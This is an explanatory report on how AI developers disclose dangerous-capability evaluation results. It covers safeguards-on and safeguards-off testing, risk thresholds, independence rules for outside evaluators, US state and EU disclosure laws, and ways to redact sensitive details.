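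Bowen and colleagues reviewed companies' reports in early 2025 and found that few gave both kinds of result. OpenAI did so for o1. Google reported dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude but didn't report how often it refused, or how the model did with its safeguards on. Meta published only one sentence about its chemical and biological tests of Llama 3.1 and didn't specify which version it had tested. In its cyber tests, Meta described some models as having no guardrails, although they still refused some requests.

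Reporting both results is more practical now that OpenAI and outside testers such as SecureBio routinely use helpful-only models. An intermediate setting is also useful. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the fault in the model's own refusals appeared only in the version with the external filters off.

One objection is that criminals could use published capability scores to choose which models to steal or jailbreak. Bowen and colleagues would make companies give both sets of results to approved government bodies, and would have them tell the public at least whether the model had crossed each threshold. That limits what an attacker learns, but the public would have to trust that each threshold is in the right place.

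### Does the evidence support the conclusion?

Even a detailed report can fail to explain why the company reached its conclusion. Critics complained in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind often asserted that a model lacked dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity without showing how the results supported this. The companies rarely made clear what score would have worried them. Some also denied models useful tools or allowed only one attempt, so a low score was weak evidence that a model lacked these abilities.

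The complaint was strongest where a model had outperformed human experts and the company still judged it safe. That judgment can be right, but the company has to explain what evidence outweighs the score. Otherwise, readers will suspect that no score would have changed its judgment.

Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish in advance which combination of results would lead them to give a model a higher risk rating. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds, and Anthropic published a threshold for each test of Claude Opus 4, but readers also need to know how the results combine. For example, OpenAI treated GPT-6 Sol as High in biology when it scored above the threshold on two of four tests. If OpenAI had announced that exceeding two thresholds would be enough, readers could check whether it applied the same standard to its next model.

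Developers have a fair reason to resist a rigid rule, because they may learn halfway through that a test is broken. Reed and colleagues would let a company depart from its published rule as long as it explained why. Readers could then judge whether the explanation was convincing.

### Reporting on the tester

A reader also needs to know who ran the test and how much freedom they had. *Audit Cards* (2025) reviewed evaluation reports and found that most left out important information such as the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and their access to the model.

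AEF-1 is a standard and checklist for outside evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published it in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its conditions. Evaluators should at least be able to send the model open-ended requests, and ideally examine its internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and how they present the results. They should also be open about their methods. In its full report on GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio reviews its own work against AEF-1.

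Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out some serious gaps in the standard's rules on conflicts of interest. The checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, could truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

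This problem has occurred in practice. One evaluator on METR's October assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but METR still answered "No" to the checklist question. METR disclosed the talks itself, which is how Bak-Coleman found them, but an evaluator who disclosed only what the question asks for would have left them out. Adding a question about recent work and job talks would fix this with almost no extra effort.

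AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose any ownership stake a competitor has in them, but it doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which assesses OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, or whether it still holds the stake. Disclosing both would let readers judge how much the connection matters.

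Adan and colleagues argue that a list of participants can hide who controlled an evaluation. In a 2025 joint test by government institutes, Kenyan researchers created new tasks and translated and annotated data. Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models. A report should state who designed the test, who ran it and who could have repeated it.

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released NIST AI 800-2, a US draft on automated benchmarks that focuses on measurement. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft asks evaluators to document what they are trying to measure, how they will use the result, and whether the benchmark measures the ability directly or is only a proxy. It also asks them to give margins of error and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark tested.

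The draft applies to language models in general, so it is useful for the cyber tests that STREAM doesn't cover. But according to the draft, automated benchmarks are less suitable when people take part or the answers are subjective, so developers still need other guidance for reporting uplift trials and expert red-teaming.

### What the law requires

Current laws require companies to publish much less than these standards recommend. A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, doesn't include how many questions a test had or how many of them the model refused. A company can therefore comply with a law that requires it to publish its framework while disclosing almost nothing about its test methods.

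California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't specify details such as sample sizes, prompts or the treatment of refusals. Companies may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

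New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a financial news site, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must then publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for incident reports. These reports can alert officials to a danger that testing missed, but they come too late to help anyone judge a model before release.

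Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could see material that the public can't. But an annual audit may come months after a model's release, and it is easier to check that a company followed its framework than that its tests were good. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys other state, federal and industry proposals for outside assessment.

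The EU relies more on confidential reporting. Its AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks and to document the results. The Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance, asks companies to give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. European officials may therefore see the kind of sample that Reed and colleagues couldn't find in any of the three system cards.

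### What developers have good reason to withhold

Some details are dangerous to publish. A list of the hardest questions about making a weapon could show an attacker what to study, and others could copy a working jailbreak within hours. Describing the prompts and tools that worked best could help someone get more out of the model. OpenAI had a similar reason for not naming the products that Astra broke into.

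Publishing all the questions would also contaminate the test, so developers have good reason to keep most of them private. Contamination is a weak reason to withhold every question, though. Reed and colleagues note that publishing a single example carries much less of this risk, and that a developer can remove sensitive details such as the name of a pathogen.

Companies also withhold information because it is commercially valuable. For instance, rivals could copy an efficient way of drawing out a model's abilities. Protecting trade secrets is legitimate, but a company can use the same reason to conceal weak evidence. McCaslin and colleagues mention the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. An AI developer that decides alone what to withhold could do the same with an alarming test result.

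Developers should normally publish the number of questions, the number of runs, the margin of error, how they treated refusals and the date they set their threshold, since it is hard to see how an attacker could use any of these. They can limit public access to more sensitive details in three main ways that still allow some scrutiny.

| Remedy | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted public summary | Anyone can check the evidence that remains | Readers may not know whether the missing evidence would change the conclusion |
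| Confidential full report to a government | Officials can examine the sensitive details | The public has to trust officials, who may lack the time or expertise to check them |
| Outside attestation | An independent expert reads the withheld evidence and publishes a verdict on it | The verdict depends on the expert's independence, access and freedom to disagree |

A redacted summary is more useful if it describes what is missing. METR did this in its October assessment of Anthropic, with a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

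McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of their public reports, give them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, also accepts in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims, though only "where appropriate". If developers decide when an outside assessment is appropriate, they may leave out the cases where confirmation would matter most.

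An attestation should describe what the outsider read and checked, and where they disagreed with the developer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a good example, although it concerns AI research rather than misuse. METR read a private version of Anthropic's report and other unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Endorsing only the overall conclusion would have hidden that disagreement.

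Keeping an evaluation's rules secret is harder to defend than keeping its sensitive content secret. The US government initially kept its voluntary framework for testing frontier models confidential. In September 2026, a coalition wrote to the president asking the government to publish the framework, while accepting that some parts might need to stay secret (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the framework, someone who heard that a model had done well in the government's review could not have known what the review required.
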